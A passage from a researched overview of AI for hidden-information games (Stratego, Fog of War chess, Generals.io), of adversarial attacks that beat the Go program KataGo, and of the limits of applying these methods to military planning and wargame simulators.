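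Finally, unless the program can calculate to the end of the game, it needs a way to value the positions where it stops. A chess program can use one number per position, but in poker a position's value depends on which hands each player is likely to hold, and therefore on how both have played so far. DeepStack's network therefore takes both players' probabilities and returns a value for every hand. ATmilitary planning program would similarly need to estimate what a half-finished battle is worth to each side, for every force the enemy might still have in reserve and given everything the enemy's earlier moves have revealed. Those estimates would also have to be accurate, because in DeepStack's theorem any error in the values adds directly to exploitability.

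## How did programs come to win at larger games of hidden information?

The search methods behind DeepStack and Libratus check every possibility for what the opponent is hiding. That is practical for the 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, but not for the more than $10^{33}$ layouts in Stratego, a board wargame in which both players arrange their armies in secret. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers built programs that play Stratego and similarly large games well, and the latest beat the best human players. Most of these programs learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, so they depend heavily on the simulator that runs those games.

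### Why a complete list stops being possible

A poker program has to consider the other hands it could have held, as well as the hands its opponent may hold. Suppose it holds two kings. The opponent's play depends on what the opponent thinks the program has, so the program must also work out how it would have played queens, or a worthless hand, and how the opponent would have responded. In hold'em this reasoning is bounded because there are only about 1.6 million ways to deal two hands, and further rounds of "I think that you think" don't add any new ones.

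Players of Fog of War chess must allow for far more possible positions, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) show in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games, and application*. The rules are nearly the same as in chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the enemy king. A player often cannot tell which of a million positions the game is in, and occasionally which of a billion. If each side reasoned fully about the other's beliefs, the two would have to consider as many as $10^{18}$ positions. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, a chain of nine "I think that you think" steps connects two positions that look completely unrelated, each only two moves into the game. The poker methods would have to construct that chain before searching from either position.

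Stratego is also too large for counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps separate totals for every information state. That was just manageable in limit hold'em, but Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put Stratego's game tree at about $10^{535}$ positions. A hand of poker ends after four betting rounds, whereas a game of Stratego can last hundreds of moves, and a piece may stay unidentified for most of them. A program therefore has no obvious point at which it can ignore earlier moves and solve a smaller problem.

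### DeepNash: learning without search

Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. The opponent sees where the pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn the two ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. Bombs and the flag cannot move, and the low-ranking spy defeats the highest-ranking piece if it attacks first. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag.

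Perolat and colleagues, most of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, built a program called DeepNash that does no search. Its neural network takes in the visible board and the last 40 moves and returns a probability for each possible move. They trained the network with *reinforcement learning*. It played against itself, and the training procedure raised the probability of moves that did better than expected.

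Self-play of this kind tends to cycle through strategies without settling on one. Regret minimisation deals with this by averaging the strategies from every round, but that is awkward with neural networks because it means either storing every old network or training another one to imitate the average, which introduces errors. The DeepMind team wanted the latest network to converge without averaging.

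Their method, *regularised Nash dynamics*, starts from a reference strategy and alters the payoffs so that a player who strays from it pays a penalty. The two sides learn in this altered game until their strategies stop changing. The result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. If player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i)$, and $-i$ stands for the opponent, the altered payoff is

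$$r_i'=r_i-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{ref}}(a_{-i})}.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. Each player's penalty for straying is added to the other player's payoff, so the altered game is still zero-sum.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on the ordinary version of matching pennies, without the double payoff for tails, where both players should choose heads half the time. They start from a reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time, with $\eta=0.2$. The strategies settle at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Using those figures as the next reference gives about 47% and 39%, and later rounds get closer to 50%. A proof guarantees that the sequence approaches equilibrium in simple games like this one, but for a large network playing Stratego,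 the team had to rely on experimental results.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and placed third in its rankings. It had learned to favor concealment. In one game it could have captured a mid-ranked piece with its second-highest-ranked piece, but it gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the stronger piece. DeepMind announced in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022) that Stratego "has now been mastered", and Physics Today headlined its report *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022).

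Both descriptions were premature. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and they could safely attack the same weaknesses repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

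### Ataraxos: self-play, guesses and a short search

Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, was the first to beat the best humans at Stratego. They described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Like DeepNash, it learns by self-play, but it also searches during the game.

The program learns through self-play, with one network arranging the pieces and another moving them. The networks train together because the arrangements determine which games the second network plays, and the results teach both. During training, *regularisation* rewards the networks for staying close to random play, which keeps them from committing too early to a narrow strategy. The *update size* limits how far the probabilities of their choices can change after each batch of games. If updates are too large for the amount of regularisation, the networks start cycling through strategies. If updates are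 always tiny, training takes too long, and if regularisation stays strong, the program never stops making weak random moves.

The team therefore begins with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduces both together. DeepNash kept the strength of the pull towards its reference strategy constant and changed the reference, whereas Ataraxos keeps random play as its reference and weakens the pull. When Sokota and colleagues reduced regularisation too fast, the program improved quickly, then lost its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit.

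They also trained the move network only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster, and the network learned more from each game.

**Guessing the hidden pieces.** A separate network then learns to guess the enemy's pieces from self-play games, in which the identity of every piece is recorded. It guesses the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, until it has a complete enemy army. Ataraxos repeats this to get a sample of likely armies, so it never needs the full list of $10^{33}$.

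**Search.** Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible enemy armies and tests candidate moves against them. It plays each continuation forward for up to 40 moves, using its own network to choose moves for both sides, and then estimates who is winning. It averages these estimates to give each candidate a value, shifts its probabilities towards the better candidates by a limited amount, and draws its move at random from the result. The version that played against humans took about 1.26 seconds per move to run 1,000 continuations.

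The limit on that final shift proved essential. Sokota and colleagues measured playing strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. The move network alone rated 2,095, and the full search raised it to 2,218. When they removed the penalty for departing from the network's choice, the rating fell to 1,733, well below the program without search. They attribute this to the unrestrained search exploiting quirks of the network that stands in for the opponent, which a real opponent doesn't share.

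The guesses about hidden pieces have a similar weakness, because they depend on the assumption that the opponent arranges and moves its army as Ataraxos would. Unsafe subgame solving in poker also relied on an assumption about the opponent's earlier play. Kubicek and colleagues note that taking a single limited step restricts both the harm a search can do and how much it can improve the strategy.

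### What Ataraxos won, and what it cost

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him. According to the team's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program, although 20 games is a short time to find a weakness.

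At the 2025 Stratego world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which uses eight pieces a side, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players. As in no-limit poker, nobody can compute a best response in full Stratego, so the program's exploitability is unknown.

Training Ataraxos took 163 million games. The self-play ran for one week on 16 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), and the guessing network took another four days on four of them. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost below $8,000 at 2025 prices. They estimate that DeepNash's training, which took about 5.5 billion games, would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at the same prices. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator. But Ataraxos also needed only a thirtieth as many games, which simulator speed cannot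 explain, and this suggests that the learning method itself had improved.

### Obscuro: searching through the fog

Zhang and Sandholm's Fog of War chess program, Obscuro, relies on computation during the game rather than on self-play beforehand. It keeps a full list of the positions consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million. On each turn, it samples a few hundred of them and builds a small game from the sample. To keep that game from growing too large, Obscuro drops a position when it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has already ruled it out.

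Obscuro then runs a form of counterfactual regret minimisation on the small game, uses the resulting strategies to decide which lines to extend, and repeats both steps until its time is up. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that assumes both players can see the whole board, provides the values at the ends of the lines. Obscuro chooses its move at random from at most three candidates.

This shortcut gives up the guarantee that safe subgame solving offered in poker, because a dropped position could in principle affect the right move, but it works well in practice. Running on consumer hardware, Obscuro won 16 games and lost four against the player who then led the chess.com ranking. The match took two days, so the human could study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against players with lower and varied ratings.

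Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions helped Obscuro a great deal. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced them with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full program took 82% of the points against the crude version. The crude version still scored 55% against the best earlier program, so the search method was itself an advance. But Obscuro needs a list of possible positions that fits in a computer's memory and an existing engine to evaluate them. Its designers acknowledge that more complex games may offer neither. Stratego has far too many possible layouts to list, and military staffs have no engine comparable to Stockfish for evaluating their positions.

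### The Generals.io agent: a simulator 10,000 times faster

Generals.io, an online strategy game, looks more like a military campaign than the other two games do. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a map of up to 23 by 23 cells, and captures territory that produces more troops. Fog hides everything beyond the cells next to a player's own. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army size but not where they are. Both players move at the same time, every half second. A player wins by capturing the enemy general.

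*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs. It learned only from winning and losing, and did no search while playing. During two months on the public ladder, it finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human.

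An earlier version had done much worse. In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), Straka attributes this to the simulator, which ran only about 3,500 steps a second. To make up for the little experience this gave it, that version began by imitating human games, received extra rewards for gaining land and troops, and trained against earlier copies of itself. It reached the top 25 on the ladder but won only about a tenth of its games against the best humans.

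Straka then dropped all three aids and rewrote the simulator to run entirely on a GPU, where it reaches 42.8 million turns a second. He also changed the network and trained for far longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed. But the new program's 260 billion time steps would have taken more than two years at the old rate.

Even with that speed, a beginner that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The team therefore started with the two generals two to six cells apart and moved them farther apart as the program improved. They also released their code, and other people soon built on it. By the time Straka wrote his account, the agent had fallen to second on the ladder.

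### What the three games have in common

| | Stratego (Ataraxos) | Fog of War chess (Obscuro) | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden information** | More than $10^{33}$ possible layouts | Often a million possible positions, sometimes a billion | Enemy base and armies under fog |
| **Length of a game** | Hundreds of moves; about 1,300 in self-play | Comparable to chess | About 730 turns in self-play |
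| **Choices per move** | Up to 33 movable pieces, most with at most four moves | A few dozen, as in chess | Hundreds of legal moves |
| **Simulator speed** | Millions of moves a second | No training simulator | 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU |
| **Training games** | 163 million | None; uses Stockfish | 260 billion time steps |
| **Strongest human opposition** | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws against Niemeijer | 16 wins, 4 losses against the top-ranked player | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two top-rated players |

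In all three games, the programmers knew the exact rules, which did not change between development and the match. Both players agreed on what counted as winning, and a computer could run as many games as the researchers wanted. Obscuro needed no training games, but Zhang and Sandholm tested their design with more than 100,000 games between versions of it and other programs. Stockfish's evaluations come from chess, which computers can simulate perfectly.

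Sokota and colleagues conclude from their results that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, mentions military manoeuvres as a possible use.

There is good evidence that the method works in games other than Stratego. Sokota and colleagues also used it to set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the leading programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Straka's group borrowed several of the method's techniques for a game with simultaneous moves and growing armies. A training run costs less than $8,000, so cost no longer limits such work to the largest laboratories.

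Money can partly make up for a slow simulator by buying more computers. If one run of a campaign simulation takes a minute, 163 million runs would take a single computer 310 years, but 10,000 computers could finish them in 11 days. If each run took six hours, the same 10,000 computers would need 11 years. A staff could shorten the scenario or simplify the simulator, but would lose some realism.

Accuracy is much harder to achieve. Straka and colleagues tested their simulator by replaying 10,000 real ranked games, and it reproduced the contents of every cell on every turn. They could do this because Generals.io is itself software, with one correct answer to what happens next. Wars leave no comparable record. There are few of them, they involve different weapons and armies, and nobody can replay one to see what another order would have achieved. Self-play also makes errors in a simulator more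 dangerous, because training favours whatever wins there. If the simulator makes one kind of attack too effective, the program will probably learn to depend on that attack.

In an article that MIT News excerpts under the title *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* (2026), Ars Technica raised the related objection that board games have fixed rules and clear winners, while military conflicts usually don't. The Ataraxos team replied that the gap is smaller than it looks, since work on any real problem starts with a simplified model. Military staffs do plan with simplified models, and a program may well find better plans within one than they can. But poker shows that a better plan within a model can be of little use outside it. Libratus corrected much of the error from its simplified model of poker by returning to the game's full rules during play, which a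 military planner can't do because war has no complete set of rules.

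## Can an opponent who studies a winning program learn to beat it?

The evidence for the programs that beat champions at Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io is mostly match records, but a program with an excellent record can still be highly exploitable. The Go program KataGo had such a record, yet researchers trained a weak player that beat it almost every time.

In rock, paper, scissors, a program can have the best record against existing opponents and still lose every game to a new one. If 90 members of a 100-player club always play rock and the other 10 always play paper, a program that always plays paper beats the 90 and draws with the 10, so it tops the club's rankings. But a newcomer who always plays scissors beats it every time. A program that chose at random would have a mediocre record in the same club, but no newcomer could do better than break even against it on average.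 More games against the original 100 members would never reveal this difference.

Self-play trains a program against copies of itself, so a program that always played paper should soon face a copy that played scissors. Idealised versions of self-play provably end at an equilibrium, but in a large game training stops long before the program has tried everything, so exploitable weaknesses can remain.

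### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns by playing against itself. It also searches before each move, and researchers measure that search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

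Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved to later versions as the attacker improved, and then let KataGo search more. They could get the network's output for any position but did not use its internal settings.

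The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After a hand-written rule limited when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new attacker found a deeper flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe and, for most of the game, estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

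This *cyclic* attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

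People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, needed a two-stone advantage when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

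Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. Human players have used the method to beat both programs and two others. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019.

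### Three attempted repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from hand-made positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the repaired program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built on a *vision transformer*, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network mainly combined information from neighbouring points, which might have explained why it misread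 large rings.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
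| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against some new attacker. The gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, took 6% as much computing to train as the program it beat. The newly trained attacker in the arms race took less than 5%. To a human, the rings of stones look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not learn from one how to defend against the next.

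Defensive training against a known attack took little computing and usually worked. The arms race also made new attacks much harder when KataGo searched deeply, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues say the bottleneck is finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training in their arms race.

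In a more recent Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that the program now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Wu explains that there are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and empty points to cover with examples, whereas people usually grasp the idea from a few. In August 2026 the KataGo project began moving its main training run to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the flaw.

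### Building a pool of opponents

KataGo trained mainly against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it explored too little because its opponent had the same strengths and blind spots. One remedy is to train against a varied pool of opponents and keep adding players that beat the current champion.

The *double-oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, does this systematically:

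1. Give each side a few strategies and solve the small game in which they are the only choices.
2. For each side, search the full game for the best response to the other side's solution.
3. Add those responses to the pool and solve again.
4. Stop when neither side can find a response that improves its result.

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose both sides start with only rock. The best response is paper. Once paper is added, the solution is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once scissors is added, the solution is to play each move a third of the time. No move beats this mix on average, so the method stops.

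The method also gives guaranteed error bounds before it finishes. Let $v$ be player 1's average payoff in the solution to the small game. Suppose player 1's best response in the full game would raise that payoff to $v+a$, while player 2's would lower it to $v-b$. The true game value must then lie between $v-b$ and $v+a$, and player 1's current strategy has an exploitability of at most $a+b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the small game's solution is an exact equilibrium of the full game.

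The method depends on the search in step 2. If that search had missed scissors, the method would have stopped early and certified "always play paper" as unbeatable. In large games nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train a neural network to find a good one, an approach called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). Any weakness the network finds is real, but a better attacker might still succeed when the network finds none. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that learned by the same method as DeepNash. Trained attackers gained less and less against Solly as its training continued, which is encouraging, but their gains are only a lower limit on its exploitability.

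DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top tier of human players in the real-time war game StarCraft II in 2019. It trained in a looser arrangement called a *league*, a pool of programs that played against each other. The main players trained against the whole pool, including past versions of themselves. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main players, and "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared across the pool. When an exploiter succeeded, its strategy joined the pool and the main players had to learn to beat it. A league provides evidence that a program withstands the exploiters its designers trained, but it has no stopping rule that certifies an equilibrium.

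Training against a pool of opponents makes programs harder to exploit in some games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods on the fighting game Street Fighter and finds that two pool-based methods, league training and PSRO, generally produced players harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a dedicated attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

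Training against a pool of opponents may not be the best way to make a program hard to exploit, either. Straka and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, which measured exploitability in standard test games. Well-tuned self-play with a simple regulariser matched or beat PSRO, a pool-based method. The Generals.io agent also trained only against its current self and still beat the best humans. KataGo's failure therefore does not prove that all self-play leaves such large weaknesses. Ataraxos learned by a method designed to prevent the cycling that leaves a strategy open to a simple counter.

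### What matches against adapting humans can prove

Pim Niemeijer's match against Ataraxos partly tested whether an opponent could learn to beat the program. Sokota and colleagues chose a long series to give him a chance to find weaknesses, but he won only one of 20 games in three weeks. They calculate that if the two players had been equally likely to win each decisive game, a result as lopsided as 15 wins to one would have had a probability of about 0.00026. They add that this calculation assumes independent games with constant odds, which is unrealistic when a human is adapting.

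Under the same assumption, one win in 20 games implies, with 95% confidence, that Niemeijer had at most about a 22% chance of winning each game. The result also makes it unlikely that he quickly found an effective trick. If he had found one after ten games that won half the time, he would have had only about a 1% chance of winning no more than one of the remaining ten. The series is good evidence that an expert can't easily find a reliable counter to Ataraxos in a few weeks.

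Niemeijer's match against Ataraxos is much weaker evidence about an attacker with a computer. Strong players used KataGo for three years without finding the cyclic attack, so a 20-game match in 2021 would probably have made KataGo look just as secure. Niemeijer also had no copy of Ataraxos to practice against over thousands of games. A harder test would be to train an attacker against a frozen copy of Ataraxos, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, so a serious attempt should be affordable.

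In a longer test against humans, the same fixed version of the Generals.io agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder over two months and won 82.5% of them. Every game was open to study. Mithraaaa played it 256 times, including some games after that period, and won 26%. This makes an easy counter even less likely, but the total doesn't show whether the 67 wins were spread evenly or came mostly at the end, which would suggest that Mithraaaa was learning to beat it.

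### Playing it safe or playing the opponent

So far the human or the attacker has adapted to the program. A program can also study its opponent and adapt, but it then gives up some of the protection of equilibrium play.

In the shelter game, the crew hides a launcher in one of 10 shelters and the attacker destroys three. If the crew uses the roadside shelter with probability $q$ and the other nine equally often, an attacker who always hits the roadside shelter and two others at random succeeds with probability $2/9+7q/9$. The table compares that attacker with one who plays the equilibrium strategy and one who chooses between those two strategies by coin toss.

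| Attacker's strategy | Crew uses the roadside shelter 20% of the time | Crew has stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 30% | 30% |
| Coin toss between the two | 33.9% | 26.1% |
| Always hit the roadside shelter | 37.8% | 22.2% |

The attacker can gain as much as it risks, so the choice depends on how sure it is that the habit is real and will continue. A crew might use the roadside shelter conspicuously for weeks, then avoid it on the night that matters. This trick doesn't work against equilibrium play, because equilibrium play ignores the crew's history.

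Some recent programs are designed to combine some of this protection with larger winnings from weak opponents. *StratFormer* first learns to recognise how an opponent plays, then learns to exploit it, with a pull towards equilibrium play whose strength depends on how exploitable the opponent is. A tenth of its training sessions are against an equilibrium player, which has no habits to exploit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses the history of earlier hands. In two miniature poker games, it won more from weak opponents than a version without that history, including opponents unlike those in its training. It also recognised strong players and adjusted to them.

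These programs work under far easier conditions than a military staff would. They play tiny games against artificial opponents, and *StratFormer* trains on runs of 250 hands against the same opponent. Its designers can also calculate exactly how exploitable each training opponent is, so they know how far the program can safely depart from equilibrium, but nobody can make that calculation for an enemy general.

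### Studying an enemy in war

War offers few repetitions, which makes it hard for either side to learn the other's habits by observation. An attacker in the shelter game would need to observe the crew on 70 to 80 nights to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20% habit, if it accepts a 5% risk of suspecting a crew that has none. Conditions in a real campaign seldom stay the same for that long, because forces move and weapons change. Each probe can also get people killed and alert the enemy that it is being studied. An opponent who could only watch a planning program's results would therefore struggle to repeat the attack on KataGo, in which the attacker learned from an enormous number of games.

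An enemy with a copy of the program could learn to beat it in private. The enemy might steal the software, capture a drone that carries it, or buy the same product, then run it in a simulator and train an attacking program against it. The attack on KataGo required only the ability to run the program. Even without a copy, an enemy could train its own program by published methods and hope that both share a flaw, as the Go programs did. The automated attacker transferred poorly to other Go programs, with win rates of 3.5% and 6.1%, but people who understood the idea behind the attack adapted it far more successfully. An attack developed this way would still work only if the enemy's simulator matched the real situation well enough.

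KataGo's developers could start on a repair because the researchers published their findings. An enemy that found a weakness in a planning program would keep it secret until an important battle, where the attack might need to work only once. The program's own estimates might give no warning, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning was highest in the positions where it was about to lose.

A force can make this harder by randomising its plans and updating its software often. In Go, even light retraining defeated a fixed attack, so a stolen copy becomes less useful once the real program changes, and the enemy may not find out until its attack fails. Libratus similarly patched its play each night. But the Go attackers beat each repaired version when they could train against it, so an update protects a force only until the enemy obtains the new version too. Before relying on such a program,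 a military would also need to give its red team a running copy and enough computing power to train attackers, because years of expert play did not expose KataGo's flaw.

Human staffs also have exploitable habits, but an opponent can't find them by making a general fight a million simulated battles, so human planners are protected from the kind of search that beat KataGo. Humans also correct some mistakes more easily. None of the Go programs given defenses against these attacks became as reliable as a human at avoiding the blunders the attacks provoke.

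## What have these methods done in military simulators and real aircraft?

Published trials of AI in military simulators have tested it much less severely than the attack on KataGo did. Most set a program against a scripted enemy or asked judges whether its plans looked workable. Results are best in air combat, where programs trained in simulators have flown a real fighter. Armed forces also keep much of this work secret, so some results may exist that outsiders have never seen. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that this secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature military planning systems are.

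### What a computer wargame represents

*Command: Professional Edition* is a commercial wargame that the US Marine Corps uses for training and analysis. According to *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2021), the Corps' Warfighting Laboratory wanted a tool that could simulate modern warfare and produce numbers to support decisions about force design. The vendor's description, which Marine Corps University reproduces, says Command covers any military engagement since the Second World War, mostly at the scale of battles and operations.

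Each ship, aircraft or missile battery in Command is a separate unit with its own speed, fuel, sensors and weapons. The software calculates whether a radar detects a target and uses random numbers to decide whether a missile hits. Players see only what their own sensors report, which may be an unidentified contact with an approximate position. They can give detailed orders, such as a new heading for one ship. They can also give general orders, such as to patrol an area and attack anything hostile, and let the software handle the details.

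Command poses a different kind of problem for a program that has learned board games. A Stratego player moves one piece per turn, whereas in Command the clock runs continuously and every unit can receive orders at any time. If 30 units each have ten possible orders, there are $10^{30}$ combinations at a single moment, although most differ in ways that hardly matter.

Orders also take a long time to show results. A tanker aircraft that takes off at dawn may determine whether an afternoon strike reaches its target. By then the program has given thousands of other orders, and it has to learn which orders contributed to the result.

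Stratego ends when a player captures the flag, but the designer of a naval scenario has to decide what counts as success. That decision can change which plan is best, even if the simulated forces and conditions stay the same. Suppose a scenario awards 100 points for sinking an aircraft carrier and deducts 5 for each aircraft lost. A program that maximises its score will lose as many as 19 aircraft to sink the carrier. If the deduction is 15 points, it will lose no more than six.

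A continuous clock also makes victories harder to interpret. A program can give new orders to 200 units every second, which no human can do, so it might win through faster control rather than a better plan. DeepMind addressed this in StarCraft II by making its program AlphaStar play under constraints like those on human professionals (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*).

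### Training an artificial commander

The American military was trying to automate battle planning long before the poker programs. Goecks and colleagues, most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe a series of projects that began in the 1990s. One project, DARPA's RAID, tried in the early 2000s to anticipate enemy battle plans and suggest responses, and game-solving algorithms were the most successful of the approaches it explored. The systems from this period worked well once somebody had described the problem precisely, but when a new weapon or tactic appeared, people had to rewrite the description by hand, which was slow and very expensive.

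Reinforcement learning seemed promising because a program could learn from experience in a simulator without being told what good tactics look like. Goecks and colleagues wanted a simulator that ran faster than real time, let software give the orders, could run many copies at once, varied its starting conditions, and represented terrain, visibility and weapons realistically. They could not find one that did all of this, so they adapted two existing systems, the video game StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim, and trained an "artificial commander" in each to lead a blue force against a red one.

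They report that the trained programs, which had no expert knowledge built in, significantly outperformed both human players and a baseline that followed military doctrine. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find effective tactics in a partly realistic battle. It is weaker evidence about war, because the battle took place on a StarCraft II map with altered units.

The opponents in such experiments are often undemanding. Goecks and colleagues describe an air-defence study by Sun and colleagues in which a trained program won more often than human experts, but the attackers followed either a fixed route and formation or a random one. The experts may have been defending sensibly against cleverer attackers than the ones they faced. In another study, by Boron and Darken, the defenders did not move at all. A program trained this way learns something close to a best response to an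 enemy that never reacts, and an enemy that does react may beat the program easily.

Walsh and colleagues, whose work Goecks and colleagues summarise, compared ten games with ten military command processes on features such as tempo, available data and how much chance affects the result. They concluded that the real tasks were very different from many of the games used to demonstrate AI, mainly because games have fixed, well-defined rules that AI programs regularly exploit.

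### From Libratus to the Marine Corps

Tuomas Sandholm founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018, a year after Libratus beat the poker professionals. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, the company aimed to apply the technology behind Libratus to other problems with incomplete information, such as wargames and military simulations. That August, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial technology, awarded the company a $10 million contract. Quartz, citing Wired, describes it as a two-year contract with the Army. The Army was also giving Sandholm's university laboratory more than $100,000 a year, partly because the Army was interested in the underlying mathematics.

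DARPA funded research along the same lines. Its programme on imperfect-information games and military decisions, SI3-CMD, aimed to extend game-solving methods to problems with several interacting participants, continuous quantities of resources, deception and extremely large numbers of possible moves. Two-player poker has bluffing and a great many moves, but it does not have several participants or continuous resources. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, and its summary gives aims but no results. Gamebreaker, DARPA's project on balance in video games, was meant to find changes to a game that would favour one side. This might help a force decide what to buy, but it does not produce a plan for using what the force already has.

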